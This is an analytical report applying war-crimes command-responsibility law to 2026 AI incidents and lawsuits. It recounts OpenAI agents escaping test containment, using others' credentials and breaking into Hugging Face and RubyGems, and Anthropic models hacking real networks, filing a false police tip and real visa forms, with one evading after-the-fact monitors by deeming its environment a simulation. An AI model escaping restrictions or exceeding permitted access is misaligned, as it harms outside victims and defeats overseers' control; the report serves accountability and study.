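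Ildephonse Nizeyimana was a captain at a Rwandan army school during the 1994 genocide. Soldiers took Rosalie Gicanda, the widow of a former king, and others from her home and killed them. In 2012 the trial judges found that Nizeyimana had authorised the killings and that a second lieutenant, Jean Pierre Bizimana, had reported back to him afterwards. These findings showed that he knew of the killings both in advance, when he could still have prevented them, and afterwards, when he could have punished the soldiers. A manager at an AI company who signs off a dangerous test and later receives the incident report would be in a similar position.

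Most evidence of knowledge is less direct than this. Milorad Krnojelac ran a prison in the Bosnian town of Foča, where guards beat the detainees. He denied knowing about it. The trial judges found that he had seen one beating and that a detainee had told him of others. Some of the injured men, a few of whom he knew personally, could hardly walk, and the judges thought this must have been obvious to everyone. They gave no weight to a conversation that another witness said he had overheard, because nothing else supported his account.

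Krnojelac's case also shows how closely a warning has to match the crime. Torture requires a purpose, such as extracting a confession, and the trial judges doubted that he knew of such a purpose. The appeal judges agreed that notice of beatings is not automatically notice of torture. But in 2003 they decided that he had enough information to be on notice of torture too, and convicted him of it.

A superior who received regular reports may still have learned nothing about crimes from them. Bruno Stojić, head of the Bosnian Croats' defence department, received reports on military operations around Prozor, including one from October 1992 confirming that Croat forces controlled the town. The trial judges found no evidence that anyone had told him about the crimes committed there that month.

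Judges also object when a court assumes that a report must have reached someone. Théoneste Bagosora was a senior official in Rwanda's defence ministry. UN peacekeepers had been receiving reports of targeted killings by soldiers, and in 2008 the trial judges found it "difficult to accept" that he was not getting similar ones. The appeal judges called this speculation in 2011. They added that the evidence concerned crimes in Kigali, the capital, so it could not show that he had reason to know soldiers would kill people in Gisenyi, a town in the north-west. An investigator likewise needs an e-mail, a meeting note or a witness to show that an alert reached the chief executive, and cannot assume it did because a well-run company would have passed it on.

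### Warnings that reach AI companies

An AI company produces far more written warnings than an army in the field does. For each warning, an investigator should ask who received it, when, and how closely it matched the later harm.

| Warning | Who usually receives it | What fixes the date | How closely it tends to match the later harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation result | The testing team, then whoever approves the release | Log of the test run, release file | Closely if the test covered the same behaviour; otherwise it shows only a general ability |
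| System card, a published summary of a model's tests and known weaknesses | Anyone, including integrators and deployers | Publication date and earlier versions | Often loosely, because it covers so many dangers |
| Red-team report, by people asked to attack the system | The staff who commissioned it | Delivery e-mail | Closely, since it usually describes an attack that worked |
| Bug report | Engineers | Ticket history | Very closely if it describes the same fault |
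| Monitoring alert | On-call staff, or nobody | Alert log, and the time someone opened it | Closely in kind, but staff may see many false alarms |
| Earlier incident | The company involved; after publication, the whole industry | Incident file, date of publication | It depends on whether the model, tools and safeguards were similar |
| Customer complaint | Support staff | Support ticket | Closely on the result, poorly on the cause |

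A warning can put one party on notice and not another. If the developer disclosed in its system card that the model tends to accept forged receipts as genuine, the integrator and the shop could have known this too. But a private red-team report held by the developer does not show what the shop knew.

A general warning is weaker evidence of what a company knew than notice of the same failure. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) describes an open letter in which 44 state attorneys general told 11 chatbot companies that they would "answer for it" if their products harmed children. After receiving the letter, the companies could not claim to be unaware of the subject. But the letter did not identify a fault that an engineer could fix, and it isn't evidence of what anyone knew before August 2025.

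An investigator can judge how specific a warning was by asking what a sensible person who took it seriously would have done. Someone warned that a company's refund agent accepts e-mails as proof of returns would make the agent confirm each return with the warehouse, while someone warned only that "AI agents can be manipulated" might respond in many different ways or not at all.

### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

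OpenAI listed many of its own warnings in the technical report it published in August 2026, after the investigation traced the intrusion to its models. The table separates what OpenAI's agents did from what its staff knew at the time, because the company reconstructed some of these events only afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who at OpenAI apparently knew then | Match with the July intrusion |
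|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tries to reach the internet through an internal software service, and fails | Nobody | The same service, but no escape |
| 13 May | An agent uses a Hugging Face user's exposed login token to look for a file | Nobody | The same outside company, and a similar use of other people's credentials |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet by a route they were not allowed to use | An internal team, which observed some of it | A similar failure of containment |
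| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents' activity inside the research network | On-call staff, who advised that there was no need to stop the test | The same kind of test, but on OpenAI's own systems |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload the software service and cause an outage; responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control of it | Incident responders | The same service and the same kind of test, three days before the agents got out |

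OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again the next day and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

The warnings that OpenAI's staff noticed in June and July concerned the company's own network. They seem to have missed the May event that most resembled the intrusion, in that it involved Hugging Face and someone else's credentials. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had notice of a security problem on its own network but not of a danger to outsiders. What the internal team saw in late May weakens this argument, because an agent that is on the internet without permission can reach other people's computers.

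OpenAI can also point out that it had repaired the weakness that the agents exploited in late June, and that they used a different, previously unknown one in July. But the earlier events were also a warning about the agents themselves, which had repeatedly gone around restrictions to finish a task. Repairing one weakness would not stop them from looking for another. A commander who hears that a soldier is violent is similarly on notice, even if he cannot predict the next victim or weapon.

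It is less clear who in the company had this information. OpenAI writes that in early July the existence and significance of the agents' improvised message board "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. But the staff who handled the alert on 27 June had already linked the activity to that message board. Either they did not pass this on, or the leaders did not grasp its importance. The on-call notes from 27 June and the messages between shifts would help show which. According to Willison's timeline, which is based on a talk by OpenAI, the company deleted the agents' messages after the outage. Whoever deleted them may have read them first, although an engineer can also clear a server without looking at its contents.

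The result depends on the standard:

- **Actual knowledge.** Nothing published shows that anyone at OpenAI knew of the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening. Some staff did know that agents had escaped their restrictions before.
- **Reason to know.** The evidence is strong for the responders who found the compromise on 5 July, and for anyone who had also heard about the unauthorised internet access in May. For the leaders, it depends on what reached them.
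- **Should have known.** This is the easiest standard to meet. A careful company that found its agents in control of an internal service would have checked what else they had done before restarting the tests.
- **Conscious disregard.** The closest evidence is the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. But the people who made it would need to have had information clearly indicating an attack on outsiders, and OpenAI's report does not show that they did.

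OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than that concession, since an earlier response might still have failed. She also writes that the company "knew in late May". One team did, but the people who ran the July tests may not have. The concession is useful to a claimant because it came from OpenAI. But early signs tend to seem clearer in hindsight, so an investigator should judge each warning by what its recipients could see at the time.

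In September 2026 Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had taken over two users' accounts at Hugging Face and probed its servers as early as 13 May (Reuters, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, in Claims Journal, 2026). Two outside experts, from the security company SentinelOne and the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, thought the activity matched what OpenAI's agents had done elsewhere. OpenAI replied that its report had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers believed the probing went beyond what the report described. Neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing breached Hugging Face or was part of the July intrusion.

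Wiedermann-Moeller called this a missed chance to prevent the July attack. He may be right, but if nobody at OpenAI saw the activity in May, it cannot prove actual knowledge or conscious disregard. If reasonable monitoring would have caught the activity, it supports a finding that the company should have known. The "reason to know" standard is harder to apply. The Čelebići judges did not require a superior to have read the information available to him, but they had in mind something like a report on his desk, and millions of unsorted log entries are not closely comparable to that.

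An attack on RubyGems, a service for sharing software, raises the same problem. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) dates the attack to May. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised its AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective found the activity. On their account, OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own agents in July, so the attack could not have warned the company then, but it would count as a warning from September onwards.

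### Raine v. OpenAI and the state lawsuits

The main warnings in the Hugging Face case reached people, whereas much of the alleged notice in *Raine v. OpenAI* consists of software-generated scores. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that his decline followed a pattern that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped".

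According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, the family alleges that OpenAI's automated moderation flagged 377 of the teenager's messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. This would be very good evidence on timing and match, because the flags came before his death and concerned the same user and the same danger.

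A score in a database doesn't prove that any employee saw it, and staff could not have read every flagged conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The family therefore has a better case that OpenAI should have known about Adam, or should have built a system that acted on its own flags, than that any employee actually knew. Investigators should ask what the software did when a score passed 90%, who chose that response, and whether anyone reviewed accounts with repeated flags.

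The family also alleges that OpenAI's written rules once required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm, and that the company changed them in May 2024 so that the model would not end such conversations. Because people wrote these rules, drafts and messages about the change could show what those people expected. The change alone doesn't prove that they disregarded a danger, because abruptly refusing to talk to a suicidal person can also do harm.

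OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT had caused it. It argued that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the filing, he told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. Both points mainly concern causation and reasonable care, but they may also help the family prove knowledge, since software that directed a user to help so often had presumably detected signs of a crisis.

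On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced lawsuits against OpenAI. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states filed separately but coordinated the suits, used the same lawyers and included long identical passages. Eight complaints that repeat an allegation about what OpenAI knew are therefore not eight independent pieces of evidence for it. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policy. The cases are at an early stage.

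The states may need less proof of knowledge under consumer protection law than the Raine family would need for punitive damages. Knowledge still matters where a state penalises only wilful violations or penalises them more heavily. It should also be easier to prove for events after the Raines sued, because their complaint gave OpenAI detailed notice of one alleged failure. The complaint does not prove the harm it describes, but OpenAI cannot later say that nobody had raised the problem.

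### The objection that using tests as evidence discourages testing

Much of the evidence in this section comes from companies' own tests, monitoring and incident reports. If courts use those records to prove knowledge, a careful developer with extensive test results would look guiltier than a careless one with none. Companies may then test less or avoid putting the results in writing.

The risk that companies will avoid testing to stay ignorant is a serious objection to any rule that punishes only actual knowledge or conscious disregard, because ignorance is then a complete defence. The objection is much weaker where the standard is "should have known". A company that never looked is then judged by what a reasonable test would have found, so it gains little by staying ignorant. Test records can also help a defendant show that it looked sensibly for the danger and did not find it. In any case,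 the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them adversarially.

The Hugging Face case suggests another limit to the objection. OpenAI's agents escaped during a safety test, so the testing was dangerous as well as informative. A rule that kept all test records out of court would protect the company by withholding evidence from a victim who had not agreed to the test.

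The objection still partly applies to voluntary work at the frontier. A laboratory that invents a new test may discover a danger that no reasonable competitor would have found, and then be the only company that provably knew about it. Strictly requiring the warning to match the harm reduces this problem. If developers test for hundreds of dangers, almost any accident will resemble something in their files, and a court should not treat a loose resemblance as notice.

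Lawmakers could also reward disclosure. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a confidential NASA-run system within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. A similar rule for AI could reduce fines for a developer that quickly reported a failed test to a regulator, while still letting people the system later injured obtain the result. The developer would still have to explain what it did after reading the result and before the harm occurred.

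## Proving failure to prevent or correct the harm

A party may have controlled an AI system and known of the danger, and still have done everything it reasonably could. To prove the last of the five links, a failure to act, an investigator has to name a measure the party did not take and show that it was available at the time.

### Necessary and reasonable measures

International criminal law requires superiors to take "necessary and reasonable measures". Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal called a measure necessary if it was appropriate to the superior's duty and showed that they had genuinely tried to prevent or punish crimes, and reasonable if it was within their actual powers.

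The duty has three parts. The duty to prevent starts when the superior knows, or has reason to know, that subordinates are about to commit a crime, and the duty to punish starts once they have committed it. Article 28 of the Rome Statute uses the word "repress" instead, which judges read as including the duty to stop a crime in progress. A superior who cannot punish the culprits directly must refer the matter to authorities who can. Galand and colleagues explain that, under Article 28, failing in any one of these parts is enough.

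A superior who could have prevented a crime does not escape liability by punishing it afterwards. Likewise, an AI company that ignored an alert cannot undo that failure by investigating thoroughly later, though a court may reduce the penalty.

Reporting harm to the authorities can be enough if the report lets them act. Ljube Boškoski was Macedonia's interior minister in August 2001, when police killed ethnic Albanians in the village of Ljuboten. The Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted him, and its appeal judges upheld the acquittal in 2010 because his ministry had told the judicial authorities about the deaths and such a report would normally have led to an investigation. An AI company that tells a regulator only about "unexpected model behaviour", without saying whose systems the model entered, gives the regulator much less information to act on.

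### The Bemba case

Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose case was discussed in the section on knowledge, led a Congolese rebel movement. In October 2002 he sent about 1,500 of its soldiers into the Central African Republic to help the president defeat a coup attempt. Over nearly five months, the soldiers murdered, raped and looted. In March 2016 the International Criminal Court's trial judges unanimously convicted Bemba as their commander, and that June they sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

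Bemba set up an inquiry, after which a military court tried seven soldiers for petty looting. He also flew to the capital, Bangui, warned his troops about their conduct, wrote to the UN's representative there, and sent a commission to a border town to look into stolen goods. The trial judges called these measures grossly inadequate and thought he mainly wanted to protect his movement's reputation. In their view, he could also have trained and supervised the soldiers properly, dismissed officers, moved units away from civilians or withdrawn them sooner.

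In June 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that most of the individual crimes in the conviction fell outside the charges, which left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of looting. They also found serious errors in how the trial judges had assessed the measures he had taken. The trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of commanding remotely, with investigators working in a foreign country and depending on its government. They had not addressed his claim that he had written to that government about the allegations. They had also held his motives against him, although a measure can be adequate even if the commander partly wants to look good.

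The majority's general points matter most for AI cases. A commander does not have to take every possible measure, and may weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks. Judges must assess his choices by what he knew at the time, because with hindsight it is easy to list the crimes alongside measures he might have taken. They must also specify what he should have done.

The two dissenting judges, Sanji Monageng and Piotr Hofmański, would have upheld the conviction. They thought the majority had picked out pieces of evidence and substituted its own view for that of the trial judges, who had heard the witnesses. Bemba had been in regular contact with his officers in the field, and by ordering inquiries and a trial he had shown that he could investigate and punish from a distance.

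Fatou Bensouda, then the court's prosecutor, called the ruling an unprecedented departure from the way the court reviewed trial judgments. The law professor Leila Sadat objected that Article 28 has no separate standard for remote commanders. Critics also feared that leaders would learn to stay far away and order token inquiries. The criticism of how the majority treated the evidence is persuasive, but the majority was right to demand that a specific missing measure be identified, and investigators of AI incidents should do the same.

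Distance is a weaker excuse for most AI developers than it was for Bemba. A developer that runs the model or keeps its traces can search those traces from its own office without a foreign government's help. Distance is a better excuse for the developer of an open-weight model.

### Whether the failure must have caused the crime

Under Article 28, subordinates must have committed the crimes "as a result of" the superior's "failure to exercise control properly". The Yugoslavia tribunal's statute had no such wording. In the Čelebići prison camp case in 1998, the tribunal's judges reasoned that causation could not be a general requirement, because failing to punish a past crime cannot have caused it. The appeal judges in Blaškić's case also declined in 2004 to require proof of causation in every case.

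Judges at the International Criminal Court have not agreed on what "as a result of" requires. The judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba in 2009 thought it enough that his failure had increased the risk of the crimes. The trial judges held in 2016 that but-for causation would certainly be enough but was more than the law required. One of them, Sylvia Steiner, would have required a high probability that proper control would have prevented the crimes or changed how the soldiers committed them. The appeal judges acquitted him without settling the question.

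Article 28's structure partly resolves the puzzle about punishment. Galand and colleagues separate the general failure to exercise control, which must have led to the crimes, from the specific failure to prevent, repress or refer them. A commander whose lax discipline led to looting and who then punished nobody meets both requirements, even though the failure to punish did not cause the looting.

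The choice of test can decide whether an AI developer is liable. Suppose a developer ignored a recommendation to install a monitor, and replays show that the monitor would have stopped 40 out of 100 harmful runs. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach, leaving out the monitor is enough if installing it was a necessary and reasonable measure. The developer is also liable on the increased-risk reading, since the monitor would have cut the risk by 40%. But the developer is not liable if the law requires proof that the monitor would probably have prevented this particular harm.

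That last reading creates a loophole if investigators test each missing safeguard separately. Three independent monitors that each stop 40% of harmful runs would together stop about 78% (1 − 0.6³). A developer that installed none of them could argue that each one would probably have failed. Investigators should therefore replay the run with all the missing safeguards in place, as well as with each one alone.

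The causal readings suit claims for damages, which normally require proof of causation. A regulator enforcing a duty to monitor or report needs something closer to the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach, because otherwise a company could neglect the duty for years and face no penalty until the neglect injured someone.

### Measures open to each party

The table lists the main measures in an AI case, with correction in place of punishment.

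| Measure | Part of the duty | Who can usually take it | Evidence of a failure to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit permissions | Prevent | Integrator, deployer | Settings on the day, and any earlier request to tighten them |
| Act on an alert | Prevent or stop | Whoever receives it | The gap between the alert and the first response |
| Suspend the agent or model | Stop | Developer, integrator, deployer or host | Activity that continued after someone with the power to stop it had the warning |
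| Fix the fault | Correct | Developer for the model, integrator for tools and instructions | The same failure after the company had closed the bug report |
| Notify victims | Correct | Whoever discovers the harm and can identify them | The dates of discovery and of the first message |
| Report to authorities | Refer | Whoever the law names, often the developer | The report, its date and what it left out |

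A measure's cost matters too. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for negligence in a case about a runaway barge. A precaution is reasonable if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. (This assumes that the precaution would work; if it only halves the risk, its benefit is half as large.)

Suppose the refund shop could have paid someone £100 a night to approve large refunds. If a sensible manager would have put the chance of a £20,000 fraud on a given night at 1%, the expected loss was £200, so the shop should have paid. At £300 a night, the precaution would not have been worth it, even though the fraud did happen. Someone judging in hindsight in effect treats the 1% as 100%, so any precaution costing less than £20,000 looks obligatory.

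Courts rarely apply the formula with real numbers, and for a new kind of AI behaviour nobody may have a good estimate of P, the probability of harm. The formula still helps an investigator ask for the right records, especially those showing what each precaution would have cost on that date and how much delay it would have caused. L, the size of the loss, should include losses to outsiders, who did not agree to bear the risk.

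### Duties to report incidents

Several laws now tell AI companies when to report.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice, with the postponed high-risk rules, from December 2027 |
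| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, which the law defines by computing power used in training | "Critical safety incidents", such as catastrophic harm or a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar incidents | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | Due on 1 January 2027 |

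Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The times in the table are the latest it may report. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must then investigate and correct the problem, but to preserve evidence, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect the authorities' evaluation of the causes until it has informed them.

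Another article of the same Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice for those developers suggests reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

All these deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident or discovers it, so a company that never checks its logs may never miss one. Reporting rules also need a duty to monitor, or at least deadlines that start when a careful company would have noticed the incident.

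The definitions also leave out much of what happened in 2026. California's law sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If an AI model breaks into a small company's database and injures nobody, the harm will usually fall far below that threshold. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observed at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

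### Anthropic's four break-ins

These questions also arise when a company finds the harm itself, as Anthropic did in 2026. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests, where it found the three break-ins already mentioned and later a fourth. In October Anthropic disclosed some milder incidents, including a false tip to the police and 20 visa applications.

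| Incident | Occurred | Discovered | Affected parties told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins | From April 2026 | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | August | Date unpublished | September |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

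In each break-in, the model's task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network, and its prompt incorrectly said it had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, knew that a misconfiguration had left the machines online.

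Anthropic didn't know about the misconfiguration, but it could still have failed to take reasonable measures. It knew it was asking capable models to hack without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so safety depended heavily on the network being closed. Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs as the tests ran, and reading more of the records afterwards. Irregular could also have taken some of these measures. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

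The effort required would be a poor excuse for not searching earlier, since Anthropic found three incidents among 141,006 test runs within a day of starting to look on 23 July. An earlier search would have been harder, though, because Anthropic had just learned from OpenAI's announcement what to look for, and even then it missed a fourth case.

Anthropic could argue more convincingly that it had to set priorities, because a company cannot secure everything at once. The Bemba majority allowed commanders to choose among measures. In April Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen security, and it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. However, it admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic had already recognised the general danger and had the staff to deal with it, so it should probably have checked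 the only barrier between a hacking test and the internet.

Anthropic also supplied unusually good evidence on causation. Its assessment of the incidents, published in September, describes tests of whether newer safeguards would have caught the behaviour. The live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught it. A second set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the most worrying case because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. On a but-for test, the absence of this second set would therefore not count as a cause of that break-in, but the open internet connection would, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened on closed networks.

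Clearer instructions would have helped some models more than others. When researchers reran part of one model's test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. The model in the most worrying case kept attacking until it had unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet. Anthropic now asks its partners to write limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact, which may be false.

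Anthropic's conduct after the discovery was mostly good. It halted its hacking tests the same day, told Irregular and began contacting the victims three days later, over a weekend, and went public three days after that. The two organisations it reached first had not noticed the intrusions. Until victims know of an intrusion, they cannot change stolen passwords or meet their own duties to warn customers. Anthropic later searched about 481 million further records and found nothing else as serious, and it gave the evaluation group METR wide access for an independent investigation.

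The UK's AI Security Institute, which reported its own incident with an Anthropic model in August, took similar steps. It began building network controls and monitoring that should block malicious agents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The fact that two organisations adopted such measures is evidence that they were feasible by August, but not that every careful tester would have had them in April.

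Reporting quickly made the account less accurate. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models pursued their task recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. An early notice should therefore give the victim the facts it needs (which systems were affected, when, and what the intruder took) and leave the explanation for later.

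### The false police tip and the White House warning

On 18 July a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page seeking information about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

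The police website treated the tip as spam and never passed it to detectives, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recommends recording separately when an incident occurs, when the company detects it and when the company notifies those affected. In this case, Anthropic took 72 days to detect the incident and another nine to give notice, a total of 81 days.

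The 72 days suggest weak monitoring. The nine days are harder to explain, because the website showed whom to contact and Anthropic had told the July victims much faster. If California's and New York's laws had covered a false tip that hurt nobody, the nine-day delay would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour one. The delay caused little or no harm under a but-for test, because the tip was already in the spam folder. A duty that applies regardless of the outcome is still useful, because a detective might receive the next false tip.

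The visa applications are harder for Anthropic to defend. Hoefer describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy would not load, the model used the real form on the State Department's website. It submitted 19 of the 20 applications in August, after Anthropic had learned that its models could mistake real systems for part of a test. A test that relies on a practice page should block access to the real one, although Anthropic could reply that the July incidents involved hacking exercises and that filling in forms looked harmless. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. It could have done so in July, though some tests would have been less realistic.

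On 9 October, the day Anthropic published these incidents, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new group of senior officials, issued a statement to all AI companies. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed it in full. The officials told companies to disclose incidents immediately, remedy any harm and prevent a repetition. They said this was "not optional" and warned against "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

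The statement set no penalty and cited no statute. It relied partly on an agreement the leading laboratories had signed in September, which President Trump called "morally binding". A court would be unlikely to fine anyone for breaching the statement alone. The statement could still affect a negligence case, because after 9 October large AI companies cannot easily claim they thought a delay of several weeks was acceptable.

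A week later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that is more useful to investigators. Hoefer explains that it covers near misses and any significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance calls for companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. An investigator can compare a company's response with each of these steps, although a company that skipped a voluntary step may have had a good reason.

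The White House group may also be urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, much as American aviation regulators do for pilots. This account comes from *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of Emergent, a software vendor.

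## Assigning responsibility when several companies' agents act together

The refund case has so far involved only one agent. Suppose that a large retailer instead handles refunds with three agents, each from a different company:

- The coordinating agent receives each claim and gives parts of the work to other agents, which it picks from an online directory.
- The document agent checks the receipt and replies "valid" if the layout, order number and price are right.
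- The payment agent pays every claim that the coordinating agent approves.

One night, fraudsters submit forged receipts with real order numbers copied from a leaked list. The document agent finds nothing wrong with them and replies "valid". The coordinating agent takes this to mean that the retailer owes a refund, and the payment agent pays. By morning the retailer has lost £1,000,000.

Each agent did what its developer had designed it to do. The document company had stated in its manual that the agent does not check whether goods have come back, but nobody at the coordinating agent's developer had read the manual, because nobody there had chosen the document agent.

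### Why the case against each company may fail

In a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan argues that the law on AI agents assumes a single agent with a known developer. She examines three legal doctrines that might help a claimant like the retailer and finds a problem with each.

Under the American rule on component parts, a company that sells a sound component is generally not liable merely because someone else built it into a dangerous product. This rule protects the document and payment companies and directs the claim at whoever assembled the product. But here software assembled the product during the run, and its developer never specified the parts. A court could probably resolve this by judging the developer's decision to let its agent pick other companies' agents and act on their answers without checking them.

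An employer's liability for its employees depends on the employer having authorised the work. The retailer authorised the coordinating agent but may not have known that the document agent existed.

The rules on joint wrongdoers let a claimant sue everyone whose wrongs combined to cause one harm. The claimant still has to prove what each company contributed, and Srinivasan points out that companies rarely log what passes between agents. California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it acted autonomously. Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which company loses this defence when three companies' systems interact, but this is a smaller problem than she suggests, because all three would lose it. Each company could still blame the other two, and the retailer could not refute this without a record of what the agents exchanged.

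American courts have sometimes helped claimants who cannot tell which defendant hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove who had fired it, so the California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. This rule does not help the retailer much, because both hunters had clearly been careless, and the retailer may be unable to show that any of the companies was careless.

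### Parallel superiors

International tribunals have heard a similar excuse from commanders. In *Prlić et al.* at the Yugoslavia tribunal, lawyers for Milivoj Petković, a senior Bosnian Croat general, argued that two chains of command had existed in parallel, making it impossible to determine who controlled the perpetrators. The trial judges rejected this in May 2013, holding that once the prosecution has proved that one superior is responsible, the responsibility of other superiors does not release him. The tribunal had already ruled in Blaškić's case that more than one person may be held responsible for the same subordinate's crime. The Case Matrix Network's digest of tribunal judgments quotes both rulings.

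Under the *Prlić* judgment, the prosecution also does not have to name the subordinates if it can identify the group they belonged to. By analogy, an investigator would not need to work out which of a hundred identical copies of an agent sent a message. The judgment makes a commander responsible even for troops placed under him only temporarily, provided he had effective control over them when they committed the crimes. The developer of a coordinating agent that borrows another company's agent for two seconds is in a roughly similar position.

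The rule holds each superior responsible only if that superior had effective control. In 2014 the Rwanda tribunal's appeal judges added a limit in the case of Augustin Bizimungu, the army's chief of staff during the genocide. They held that the ability to prevent or punish a crime counts as effective control only if the superior already stood above the perpetrators in some hierarchy. A bank that could have blocked the retailer's payments but had no say over the agents would therefore not resemble a superior, although banking law might give it other duties.

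In the retailer's case, the coordinating agent's developer could have made its agent wait for the warehouse to confirm each return. The payment company could have delayed payments to new accounts, and the retailer could have capped the nightly total. Any of these measures would have prevented most of the loss, and none of the three can excuse itself by pointing to what the others could have done. The document company has a better excuse. It could have influenced the outcome by replying "format correct" instead of "valid", but it had little control because it could not stop a payment.

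### Joint criminal enterprise

Prosecutors can avoid having to prove control if they can show that the accused shared a criminal purpose with the perpetrators. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges set out this doctrine, joint criminal enterprise, in 1999. The prosecution must prove three things:

1. **A common purpose.** Several people shared a purpose that was criminal or that they meant to achieve through crime.
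2. **A significant contribution.** The accused did something that significantly helped, even if the crime would have happened anyway.
3. **Intent or foresight.** The accused intended the crime. In the doctrine's extended form, it is enough that the accused intended to further the common purpose, could foresee that another member might commit a further crime, and willingly took that risk.

In the 1999 case, the judges used the extended form to convict Duško Tadić of killing five men, though nobody proved that he had shot any of them. He belonged to an armed group that attacked the Bosnian village of Jaskići, where attackers killed the men. The judges held him responsible because he had joined a plan to drive non-Serbs out of the region by force, and it was foreseeable that people would die.

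### The Thaçi judgment

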